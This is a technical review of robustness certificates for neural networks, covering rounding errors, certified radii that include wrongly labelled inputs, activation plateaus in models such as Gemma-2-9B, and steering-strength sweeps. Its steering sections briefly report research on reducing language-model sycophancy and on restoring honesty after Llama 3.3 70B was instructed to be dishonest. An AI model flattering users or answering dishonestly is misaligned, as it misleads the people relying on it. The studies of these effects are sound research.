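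In float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, the method certifies nothing. One operation can introduce an error of 1 part in 2,048, and a CIFAR-10 network's first layer adds up 3,072 products, so the worst-case error can exceed the quantity being computed. The networks may still be stable in practice, since the false certificates Murray found in float16 had radii below 0.01. Many chips add up float16 products in float32, which the theory doesn't yet cover. The result still supports Brau and colleagues' caution about LipNeXt's 16-bit arithmetic, although Murray didn't test LipNeXt.

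The new certifier rejected every false certificate from these experiments. It also cut the 19-hour calculation for CIFAR-10 to about 20 seconds by running Gram iteration in float64 and tracking the rounding error. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program and could contain a bug of the kind found in GloRo.

Rounding is a larger problem for certificates that keep the model secret. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a customer that a company ran a certification algorithm correctly on its network, without revealing the weights. These proofs use whole numbers in a finite range, so they must represent fractions with a fixed number of digits, which loses more precision than floating point does. According to *Azkaban* (2026), earlier protocols did not account for the resulting errors, so a customer could receive a valid proof of a false certificate.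 Azkaban adapts interval arithmetic to this setting. The paper describes it as the first zero-knowledge system for certifying robustness.

### True certificates for the wrong answer

A certified radius can be true and still include inputs that the network gets wrong. Suppose that in the running example the correct answer changes from positive to negative at x = 1, while the network changes its answer at x = 0.5. A certified radius of 2.5 at x = 3 would be true, but it would guarantee the wrong answer for every x between 0.5 and 1. Any certified radius above 2 would be too large, because it would extend past x = 1.

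Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such errors on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then made the original look more like that digit, changing no pixel's value by more than a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled the results, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them gave it the same new label.

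With an l-infinity limit of 0.3, people relabelled 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, they relabelled 37% and 88%. A limit of 0.4 lets an editor raise black pixels from 0 to 0.4 and lower white pixels from 1 to 0.6. This leaves a contrast of only 0.2, so a careful editor can erase one stroke and draw another.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network from 2019 with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human labellers only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The network kept its original answer, as certified, although the digit had changed.

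Certified robust accuracy doesn't reveal this error because it uses the original label for every image in the ball. Training doesn't prevent it either, because MNIST's centred, cleaned-up digits include few examples of one digit faintly drawn over another. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to resist larger perturbations, the networks' labels for these altered digits matched people's labels less often. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

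The l-infinity radius of 0.4 is unusually large, and most certified radii for colour images are too small for this problem to be common. But it does occur at the standard attack radius for CIFAR-10. Some of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid looked like another class. A network certified at that radius would have to give them the same answer as the original images.

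### Rotation, fog and rewording

Conversely, a norm ball leaves out some changes that don't affect an image's meaning. If a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and two wide moves sideways by one pixel in an MNIST image, 20 pixels turn black and another 20 turn white. This change has an l2 norm of √40, or about 6.3, and an l-infinity norm of 1. The l2 norm is about 20 times the radius of 0.3 in the valid MNIST certificates, although nobody would read the digit differently. A small rotation can have a similar effect.

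A harmless change to an image can also have a larger norm than one that replaces the object in it. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation with an l2 norm of 19. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by a tenth of the range, as a change in the weather could, is a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 39. An l2 ball around the goldfinch photograph large enough to include the brightened version would therefore also include the pineapple version.

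Distance is even less informative for text. Adding the single word "not" to a sentence may reverse its meaning, while a faithful paraphrase can change every word.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that no simple choice of distance will solve this in general. Finding a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use that distance to label any new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

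Certificates don't have to use norm balls, and researchers have developed them for some of these other changes. A rotation depends only on its angle, so a verifier can divide the range of angles into short intervals, bound each pixel's value over each interval, and check the network on the resulting sets of images. Randomized smoothing can add noise to the angle instead of the pixels. If successive rotations added up exactly, noise with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a 90% vote would certify all rotations up to 12.8 degrees. Because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels, they don't add up exactly, and the certificate must allow for that error. For text, a verifier can check every combination of words from fixed lists of synonyms, or bound the network's output over all of them at once.

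Each of these methods needs a precise description of the allowed changes. A certificate for simulated fog covers only fog generated by a particular formula, and real fog may look different. A certificate based on a synonym list covers single-word substitutions but not a rewritten sentence. Even listed synonyms, such as "warm" and "hot", may be interchangeable in one sentence but not in another.

The ACAS Xu properties avoid part of the problem because they specify which advice is acceptable in each region, so a proof rules out wrong advice as well as unstable advice. Engineers could write such properties because the networks have only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, whereas nobody can write a comparable rule for which arrays of pixels show a goldfinch.

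## Perturbing the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B

Distance is a poor measure of change for text, but a language model represents every token internally as a vector, which researchers can change by any amount in any direction.

In a typical experiment, researchers run the model on a prompt and record the residual stream, which is the vector for each token that every layer adds its output to. They run the prompt again, but after an early layer they replace one token's vector with a perturbed one and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measure the effect either as the distance between the two runs' activations at a late layer or as the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They repeat this with increasingly large perturbations, which gives a perturbation-strength sweep applied partway through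 the network.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran such sweeps on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They rotated the last token's activation, taken from early in the network, towards random directions. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and they called this flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change almost immediately.

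A rotation of 40 degrees moves the tip of a vector by 68% of the vector's length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that these activations have a typical length of about 56, and that the activations of two unrelated texts are about 40 apart on average. The rotation therefore moves an activation by about 38, so a random perturbation can be nearly as large as the difference between unrelated texts and still have little effect.

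Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that perturbations towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than random ones did. Heimersheim later became less confident in that result, because the choice of random baseline might explain most of the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, shifted a model's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output of a small Qwen2 model stayed close to its starting point, jumped, and then stayed close to its end point when the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "very" replaced by "in". The output changed steadily between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which they took as a sign that both prompts lie in the same stable region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts,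 the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and almost absent in models with random weights.

Plateaus seem to come mainly from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately between the attention layers. When Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation plateaus*) froze the output of these blocks in GPT-2 Large at its average over the sweep, the plateaus disappeared. Freezing the attention outputs had little effect. Each extra layer between the perturbation and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jumps sharper.

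The running example, s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) − 0.5, has a plateau of the same shape. As x decreases from 3, the score stays at 0.5 up to a displacement of 2 and falls to zero at a displacement of 2.5. This plateau also depends on the nonlinear layer. At x = 3 the activation after that layer is (3, 2), and only subtraction follows, so even a small perturbation of the activation can change the score. Rotating the activation by 5.7 degrees at constant length can flip the decision.

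### Rotation at constant length

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether plateaus end sooner in directions that carry meaning. Many researchers think that language models represent each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, and that the models have more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. According to a 2024 theoretical paper, a network computing with such features has to suppress this interference without suppressing the features. If so, it should respond more strongly to a perturbation along one feature than to an equally large one spread over several.

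Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly studied Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with about 9 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the exception among the model families they examined, without giving details. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, perhaps because they rotated activations instead of moving them in a straight line between prompts.

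They perturbed the last token's activation a at layer 2 and measured the l2 distance between the perturbed and original activations at layer 40, the second-to-last. To rotate a by an angle α towards a direction d, they computed

a(α) = cos α × a + sin α × ‖a‖ × d⊥/‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. The result always has the same length as a, so this is a norm-matched perturbation. Adding a vector instead would change both the direction and the length of the activation, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

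The response at each angle is the median over 30 anchors, which are activations from five-token snippets of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold T. For each pair of directions, T is half the smaller of the two maximum responses that the directions can produce alone. For directions representing wealth and gender, T was about 139.

The researchers first tried a single threshold T for all directions. With KL divergence as the measure, some directions were about 70 times as sensitive as others, so the least sensitive never reached the threshold and the most sensitive crossed it almost at once. Setting T separately for each pair solves this, but angles from different pairs are then not directly comparable. A plateau-breaking angle also isn't a robustness radius, because the predicted token may change before or after the response crosses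 T, and a median over 30 anchors can hide one with a very short plateau.

### Single directions and mixtures

The researchers built 33 contrastive directions, each the average difference between the activations of matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Fourteen represent concepts such as wealth or tense, ten represent natural languages and nine represent programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs of directions that were nearly perpendicular.

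To mix two directions, they first made them exactly perpendicular to each other and to the activation. The mixture is

d(φ) = cos φ × d₁ + sin φ × d₂

so φ = 0 gives d₁ alone, 90 degrees gives d₂ alone and 45 degrees gives an even mixture. They then assumed that the response depends only on the sum

w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p

where v₁ and v₂ are the components of the perturbation along the two directions, w₁ and w₂ are the sensitivities to them, and p is an unknown exponent. This ignores any effect on other features.

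Rotating by α towards d(φ) gives the components ‖a‖ sin α cos φ and ‖a‖ sin α sin φ. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches some level ξ. If d₁ alone breaks it at the angle α₁, then w₁(‖a‖ sin α₁)^p = ξ, and the same holds for d₂ and α₂. Substituting these values for w₁ and w₂ makes ξ and ‖a‖ cancel:

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This equation describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse when p is 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p grows. The researchers measured the breaking angle for many mixtures and chose the p that fitted best. For wealth and gender, p was 2.40, and the measured points were 1.2% away from the curve on average.

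An exponent p above 2 means that the model is more sensitive to the single directions than to their mixtures. Suppose both directions break the plateau at the same angle. In an even mixture, each component is 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the whole perturbation. If p = 2, the squares of the components add up to 1, so the mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. By Pythagoras' theorem, this is true of any two perpendicular directions in the same plane, so the model is equally sensitive to all of them. If p = 3, the cubes add up to only 0.71, so the mixture has to be 12% larger to break the plateau. For any p, sin α has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

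Superposition also rules out p = 2 as a complete account. If p were 2, the response would be a quadratic function of the perturbation, with no more independent sensitive directions than the residual stream has dimensions (3,584 in Gemma-2-9B). The response therefore couldn't be stronger for each of a larger number of features than for all mixtures of them.

### Exponents in six models

The researchers compared contrastive directions with two other kinds that might match the model's features. One kind came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to approximate activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The other came from MELBO, which searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the formula for an even mixture to each mean exponent.

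| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra sin α for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The effect is small. If two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 30 degrees, an even mixture breaks it at about 32. The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions, whose interval lies well above those of all three controls, and weakest for MELBO, whose interval almost includes 2. The random-prompt differences are the most demanding control because, like contrastive directions, they are averaged differences between real activations, but without a shared concept.

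The contrastive result also held in five other models: Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes to the layers, threshold, anchor source and response measure. Adding vectors instead of rotating also left the exponent above 2. Gradually turning contrastive directions towards random ones lowered it from about 2.4 to 2.0.

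Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-9B, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a toy network whose features they did know. It has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs with 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Its true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values for contrastive directions in language models. The exponents in Gemma-2-9B might therefore be low because the tested directions only approximate its features. However, the toy network is very different from a language model, and they put little weight on its exact values.

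A high exponent alone doesn't show that a direction is a feature. Preliminary searches for the directions with the highest exponents turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Other explanations of plateaus

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may have a cause other than error correction between features. Training may have made the model robust around the activations it usually produces, whatever directions its features have. Alternatively, real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and later layers may move perturbed activations back towards it. They point out that either explanation would still leave the difference between exponents of 2.4 and 2.0 unexplained.

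*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for broad basins in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. A basin is a region where later layers pull nearby activations closer together, relative to the space around it. Paths between two natural activations usually crossed a barrier where the layers stretched the space instead. Synthetic activations with matching statistics also lay in regions where the layers stretched the space little, but paths between them mostly crossed no barrier.

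Basins might explain the exponents too. A contrastive direction joins two groups of real activations, so following it could lead across a barrier sooner than a mixture would. The random-prompt control doesn't rule this out, because an average of 30 unrelated differences needn't point from one basin towards another. Testing this explanation would require measuring exponents and barriers along the same directions.

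### How disturbances change across later layers

Finlayson and colleagues also injected synthetic activations into Llama and followed them through later layers. Natural activations usually grow moderately in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance often shrink. After several layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at nearly the natural rate. This suggests they had moved into more natural regions, though not necessarily to where the original activation would have gone.

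In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without an added concept vector. The cosine similarity between the two runs' residual streams rose back towards 1 over later layers, and the component of their difference along the added vector shrank roughly exponentially. They concluded that the network actively weakens perturbations.

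Neither measurement proves that the whole disturbance shrank. Cosine similarity rises when the residual stream grows, even if the disturbance stays the same size. For example, a perpendicular disturbance of length 6 turns a vector of length 10 by 31 degrees but a vector of length 60 by only 6 degrees. The other measurement covers a single direction, and later layers may have turned the disturbance toward other directions.

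The same paper contains evidence that some of the disturbance survived. The researchers added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence they had changed. A prediction read from layer 4 was right 28% of the time, compared with 72% at layer 20. Attention had apparently carried information about the disturbance to the final token even as the vector's original direction faded.

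Some very small disturbances grow instead. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) tracked rounding errors through language models and found that in early layers they either died out completely or grew rapidly, depending on the input. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also reports signs of deterministic chaos in the internal dynamics of language models. An average recovery curve can therefore hide individual inputs on which the disturbance grows.

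### The size of the change and the answer

A large internal change is only weak evidence that the answer will change. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in six ways and gave them to Qwen3-32B. Of 2,394 rewrites of questions it had answered correctly, 193 led to a wrong answer. For the 92 questions where some rewrites led to errors and others didn't, the researchers compared each harmful rewrite with each harmless one for the same question. The harmful one had moved the final token's activation further at a late layer in about 68% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

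The growth of the difference over the next two layers was more informative, at 78%, and combining the two measures gave 81%. The prediction margin on the original question also helped to predict errors, as expected if a larger margin leaves more room for change. However, the growth ratio describes one pair of runs, and Hu and colleagues state that it is neither a Lipschitz constant nor a robustness certificate.

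Moving the activation halfway back to its value for the original question restored the correct answer in 51.4% of 72 failed cases. Equally large changes in random directions did so in 2.8%. In a larger set of 187 failures, fully replacing the final token's activation restored 80.7% of the answers. The other failures persisted because the rest of the model was still processing the rewritten question, including the activations of its earlier tokens.

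### Certificates from a hidden layer

A sweep tests a limited number of directions. The earlier Lipschitz radius, M/(L√2), could certify an activation against perturbations in every direction. Here, M is the margin between the two highest next-token scores, and L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of only the layers after the activation.

In the running example, the only operation after the activation (3, 2) is a subtraction. Its Lipschitz constant is √2, and because the network has a single score, the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, which is also the exact radius. Lowering the input x from 3 to 0.5 moves the activation from (3, 2) to (0.5, 0), a distance of 3.2, before the decision flips. A sweep restricted to activations produced by real inputs would therefore overestimate the worst-case radius by a factor of nine.

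For a transformer, L has to be a local bound around the recorded activation because attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Layer normalization limits the inputs to attention, but only loosely. In GPT-2 small, a normalized vector has 768 entries with a root-mean-square of 1, so a single entry could be almost 28. Attention then multiplies pairs of perturbed vectors, and methods that bound the two vectors separately don't account for how their changes cancel. The resulting errors accumulate over the remaining layers. At the output, the top token must also keep a higher score than every other token in the vocabulary, which has more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2.

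Splitting the problem into cases would also be difficult. Janiak and colleagues found that a path crossing a single boundary between stable regions could switch the signs of the inputs to hundreds or thousands of neurons. A verifier that handled each combination of signs separately might have to check an enormous number of cases within one plateau.

Certificates for individual parts are easier to build. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs one for a single attention module. It proves that the highest attention score in each row stays the highest throughout the allowed region, then bounds how far the module's output can move. Combined with a Lipschitz bound on the later layers, this bound proves robustness if the margin is large enough. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives probabilistic bounds for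 single modules, which loosen in proportion to the module's Lipschitz constant.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest to certifying a whole pretrained language model. They perturbed the vectors that enter the first layer of GPT-2 small, changing every entry for every token by up to 0.002. They used sets described by polynomials, which keep track of the products inside attention. They reported that the predicted token would stay ahead of the 19 other leading candidates for 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary for 20.

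These results aren't fully proven. The method replaces the layers with a linear approximation and has to allow for the approximation's error. Zhang and colleagues estimated this error by sampling and doubled the estimate for safety, but sampling can miss the worst case. They also have a provable bound on the error, but it is much looser, at least 75 times the sampled estimate on a small four-layer transformer. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a small BERT model, which is encouraging but doesn't prove the results.

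Their results for attention in the first layer don't rely on sampling. With changes of up to 0.001, they proved in 70.2% of cases that the token receiving the most attention would stay the same, and attacks showed that the true share was at most 72.7%. In the second layer, where the results again rely on sampling, the corresponding figures were 47.9% and 78.1%. For the larger GPT-2 medium, the second-layer calculation took about 45 minutes per input.

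The perturbations are also very small. A change of 0.002 in every entry has an l2 length of about 0.055 per token, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it is at most about 7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbour. The 40-degree plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel measured one layer later correspond to a displacement almost 700 times as long, although they perturbed only one token and in random directions. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier verification of a complete language model with 124 million parameters, and Gemma-2-9B has more than 70 times as many.

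Randomized smoothing could avoid the Lipschitz bound by adding noise to the activation and running only the later layers on each noisy copy. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) does this for image classifiers, adding noise to the latent vectors that encode the images. In GPT-2 small, noise with σ = 1.37 would typically move the activation a distance of 38, about as far as a 40-degree rotation would. If 99% of the copies led to the same token, the certified radius would be 3.2, or about 6% of the activation's length. Plateaus make such agreement plausible, but a low KL divergence doesn't establish it, and the certificate would again cover only the vote among the noisy copies.

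## Steering-strength sweeps in language models

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change what the model writes. The direction, called a steering vector v, might represent cheerfulness or a formal tone. At one layer, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. If α is too small, the text hardly changes, and if it is too large, the text falls apart. A steering-strength sweep increases α in steps and records two quantities at each step: how strongly the text shows the intended property, and how coherent it still is. It resembles the dose-response curves that pharmacologists draw for a drug's benefits and side effects.

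Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector by subtracting a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from its activations on "Love". With this vector added, Llama 3 8B wrote positive continuations for 67% of negative film reviews, compared with 42% without steering. The text also became less fluent, as its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2. Turner and colleagues noted that the strength can't increase indefinitely. When they added a wedding vector multiplied by 100, GPT-2-XL still wrote about weddings, but in broken sentences.

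### Strength relative to the activation

The steering strength α, like the size of any hidden-layer perturbation, has to be judged relative to the length of the activation. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used steering to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. They scaled every steering vector to length 1, then swept α from −5,000 to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only from −500 to 500 on Qwen 3 32B. They attribute the tenfold difference to Qwen's smaller activation norm at the steered layer, although they set the ranges by hand after seeing where the text broke down. In one test, they mistakenly kept Gemma's default strength of 2,000 for Qwen, and all 16 of Qwen's answers were repetitive non-answers.

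Because layer normalization rescales the input to each later block, the blocks respond mainly to the direction of h + αv. For a given h and v, that direction depends only on the ratio

α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

The running example has no such rescaling, but it shows why raw strengths aren't comparable. At x = 3, a unit vector in the worst direction flips the decision at α = 0.35, the radius found earlier for the activation (3, 2). This is 0.098 times the activation's norm. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the activation becomes (30, 20) and the flip now takes α = 3.5, which is still 0.098 times the norm.

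Other researchers report steering strength in units that do not give its ratio to the activation norm. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference between two activations by a coefficient. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales the vector so that α = 1 covers the average gap between, for example, honest and dishonest responses. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) combines several writing styles and sets α to twice the average norm of its steering vectors. This gave α values of 30 and 58 at two layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but 4 and 8 at the same layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

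### Random vectors as a control

Turner and colleagues also added random vectors to GPT-2-XL to test how robust it was to arbitrary changes. Random vectors now serve as a control for steering. If a random vector of the same length works as well as the chosen one, the chosen direction doesn't explain the effect.

Kelkar and colleagues compared a vector built to control sycophancy with ten random vectors. They measured each model's preference for the answer that agreed with the user as a difference in log probability. On Gemma, the sycophancy vector lowered this preference by 0.88, while random vectors at the same strength lowered it by 0.22 on average. On Qwen, the reductions were 1.97 and 1.10, and the effects of the random vectors varied widely. Part of the effect on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. The share of sycophantic answers differed more clearly,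 falling by 21 percentage points with the sycophancy vector and by 5 with random ones.

The random-prompt differences that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used would be a more demanding control.

### A theory of steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how α should affect a simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of words, called concepts, and each context (the text so far) contains words from only one concept. The probability of the next word depends only on the context's concept, and each word is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other. The model gives each context its own vector h, which training can set freely, and multiplies h by a matrix to get a score for every word. Taimeskhanov et al. assume that training has made the model's probabilities match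 the data exactly. The steering vector is the average h of contexts with the target concept minus the average h of contexts without it.

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. Adding αv to h therefore adds αM(z) to the score of each word z, again up to a constant. Here M(z), the word's log-odds, is its average log-probability in the target contexts minus its average log-probability in the others. The steered probability is proportional to

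p(z) × exp(αM(z))

For example, suppose that "happy" has a probability of 4% in ordinary contexts and 30% in joyful ones, that "ecstatic" has 1% and 20%, and that all other words together have 95% and 50%. Steering an ordinary context towards joy then gives:

| Strength α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 13.0% | 5.3% | 18.3% | 81.7% |
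| 1 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 34.5% | 61.4% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 82.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

At α = 1 the model reproduces the joyful distribution exactly. Beyond that it exaggerates, and eventually it writes "ecstatic" almost every time.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most words, such as "happy", rises to a single peak and then falls as the steering strength α increases. A word gains probability as long as its log-odds are above the model's current average, which rises with α. The exceptions are the words with the highest log-odds, which keep gaining, and those with the lowest, which keep losing. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it, so there can be a range of strengths at which the model favours the concept but doesn't yet put nearly all its probability on a few words. The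 peaks also depend on the context, so the best strength varies with the prompt.

The total probability of the target concept always rises with α, roughly in an S shape. Its formula is the hyperbolic tangent of a possibly nonlinear function of α, so the curve can be asymmetric. If a concept includes neither the token with the highest log-odds nor the one with the lowest, the paper's formula implies that its probability approaches zero at large strengths in either direction, although the paper describes this as a return to the unsteered value.

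For small α, the model's average loss rises by about

½Vα²

where V is the variance of the log-odds over the possible next words, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss. Doubling a small strength therefore does four times the damage. In the example, V is 0.39 for an ordinary context. At α = 0.1 the loss rises by 0.002, as the formula predicts, but at α = 1 it rises by 0.50, two and a half times the prediction.

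Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always hurts performance averaged over all text. Steering can still improve predictions on the target topic. For example, Turner and colleagues' wedding vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity on wedding-related sentences by about 12%.

At very large strengths, the simplified model gives all the probability to the words with the highest log-odds, and its loss grows without limit. Real transformers should behave differently, because normalization keeps what the later blocks add bounded while αv grows, and the final normalization removes the length of the result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the scores approach those the model would compute from v alone, so the prediction no longer depends on the prompt. The loss therefore levels off, whereas accuracy under attack has to fall to zero as perturbations grow.

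### Comparison with eleven real models

They tested these predictions on twelve concepts, including joy, optimism and mathematics, and on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. To make each steering vector, they averaged activations over 500 texts with the concept and 500 without it.

The loss matched the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, it was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths in every model. As predicted, the probabilities of most tracked words peaked, while a few rose throughout. At α = 200, steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness" and "laughter". However, the words with the highest log-odds generally dominated only when the researchers steered the last layer. The simplified model has no layers after the steered activation, so it can't account for the effects of later layers, including the activation plateaus described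 earlier.

The predicted S-shaped curve was less reliable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts at each strength and used another language model to judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false" across the wider set of tests. Curves were cleaner for joy than for harder concepts such as lying, and steering early layers gave weaker results. Some curves dipped partway up. In some of these cases, a punctuation mark had become the most likely next token, which led to degenerate text. In another, the judging model had counted loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", and stricter instructions removed most of the false early rise.

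The judge's original instructions were to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. Gibberish could therefore receive a concept score of 100%, so a sweep needs a separate measure of coherence.

### The smallest strength that works

To compare vectors or models, researchers often reduce the two curves to one number. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use the smallest α that makes a chosen behaviour at least 10 percentage points more frequent. They tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on directions from sparse autoencoders. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 directions had thresholds between 2 and 10, with a median of 3. The other 12 did not produce the required increase at any strength tested, so their thresholds, if they have them, are above 20. The grid is also coarse, so a recorded threshold of 5 means only that 3 was too weak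 and 5 was enough.

This number is like the size of a successful attack in that a different direction might produce the same shift with a smaller change. Unlike a plateau-breaking angle, it depends on the text the model writes, not on the model's later activations.

Errors in detecting the behaviour change the measured threshold. Khan and colleagues' keyword classifier found only 57.5% of true instances. If it missed the same share at every strength and produced no false positives, the true rate would have to rise by 17 percentage points for the measured rate to rise by 10. They acknowledge that their thresholds are probably too high. They also discarded degenerate text, such as outputs that repeated one token more than 15 times in a row. This removed about 24% of the results at layer 20, so some thresholds may be based on an unrepresentative sample.

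### The effect at a fixed coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, report how strongly the text shows a trait when its coherence is 80 out of 100. A language model assigns both scores. The search for the right steering strength α starts with the interval from 0 to 10. If coherence at the midpoint is above 80, the search continues in the upper half, otherwise in the lower half. After ten halvings the interval is less than 0.01 wide. Heyman and Vandeputte then interpolate the trait score between the results with coherence closest to 80 on either side. If the trait score is 60 at a coherence of 82 and 66 at a coherence of 79, the reported score is 64.

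Which of two steering methods scores higher can depend on the coherence level at which they are compared. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that sets a separate strength for each token scored 96.8 at coherence 80, while one with a constant strength scored 89.0. At the coherence that ordinary prompting achieves, the per-token method scored 45.0 and the constant-strength method scored 50.1.

The search also assumes that coherence falls steadily as α increases. Even where it does, the trait score may not keep rising. Some of Heyman and Vandeputte's curves include a region where the trait and coherence scores both fall, which they call oversteering. Readers can't tell how close the method is to oversteering from its trait score at one coherence level.

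Herbster and colleagues choose the layer and strength with the highest trait score among those that keep at least 90% of normal coherence. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest, which lowered its honesty score from 93 to 24, and then steered it towards honesty. At the chosen setting, honesty recovered to 75, with a coherence score of 89 compared with the normal model's 95.

### The strength at which coherence fails

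A third way to summarize a sweep is to report the upper end of the useful range. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding this limit, the largest strength before the model's predictions collapse onto a few words or stop depending on the prompt. They then propose choosing the strength within the range that makes the concept most frequent without raising the loss by more than a set amount.

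The strength at which steering degrades a model's output can be close to the strengths people use. Kelkar and colleagues' most effective vectors on Qwen worked best at a strength of 200, while at 500 another vector made the model repeat "the truth that is the truth". Herbster and colleagues' compassion vector worked best at α = 2. At α = 4 and above, the average response grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the 1,024-token cap, which suggests that many responses ended only because they reached it.

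Dividing a vector's failure strength by its working strength cancels the units, so the ratio can be compared between models. For the compassion vector, it is about 2. The ratio depends on the definition of failure. Kelkar and colleagues' automatic test checks whether a model's choices between two answers have become almost random, but not whether the model would write either answer.

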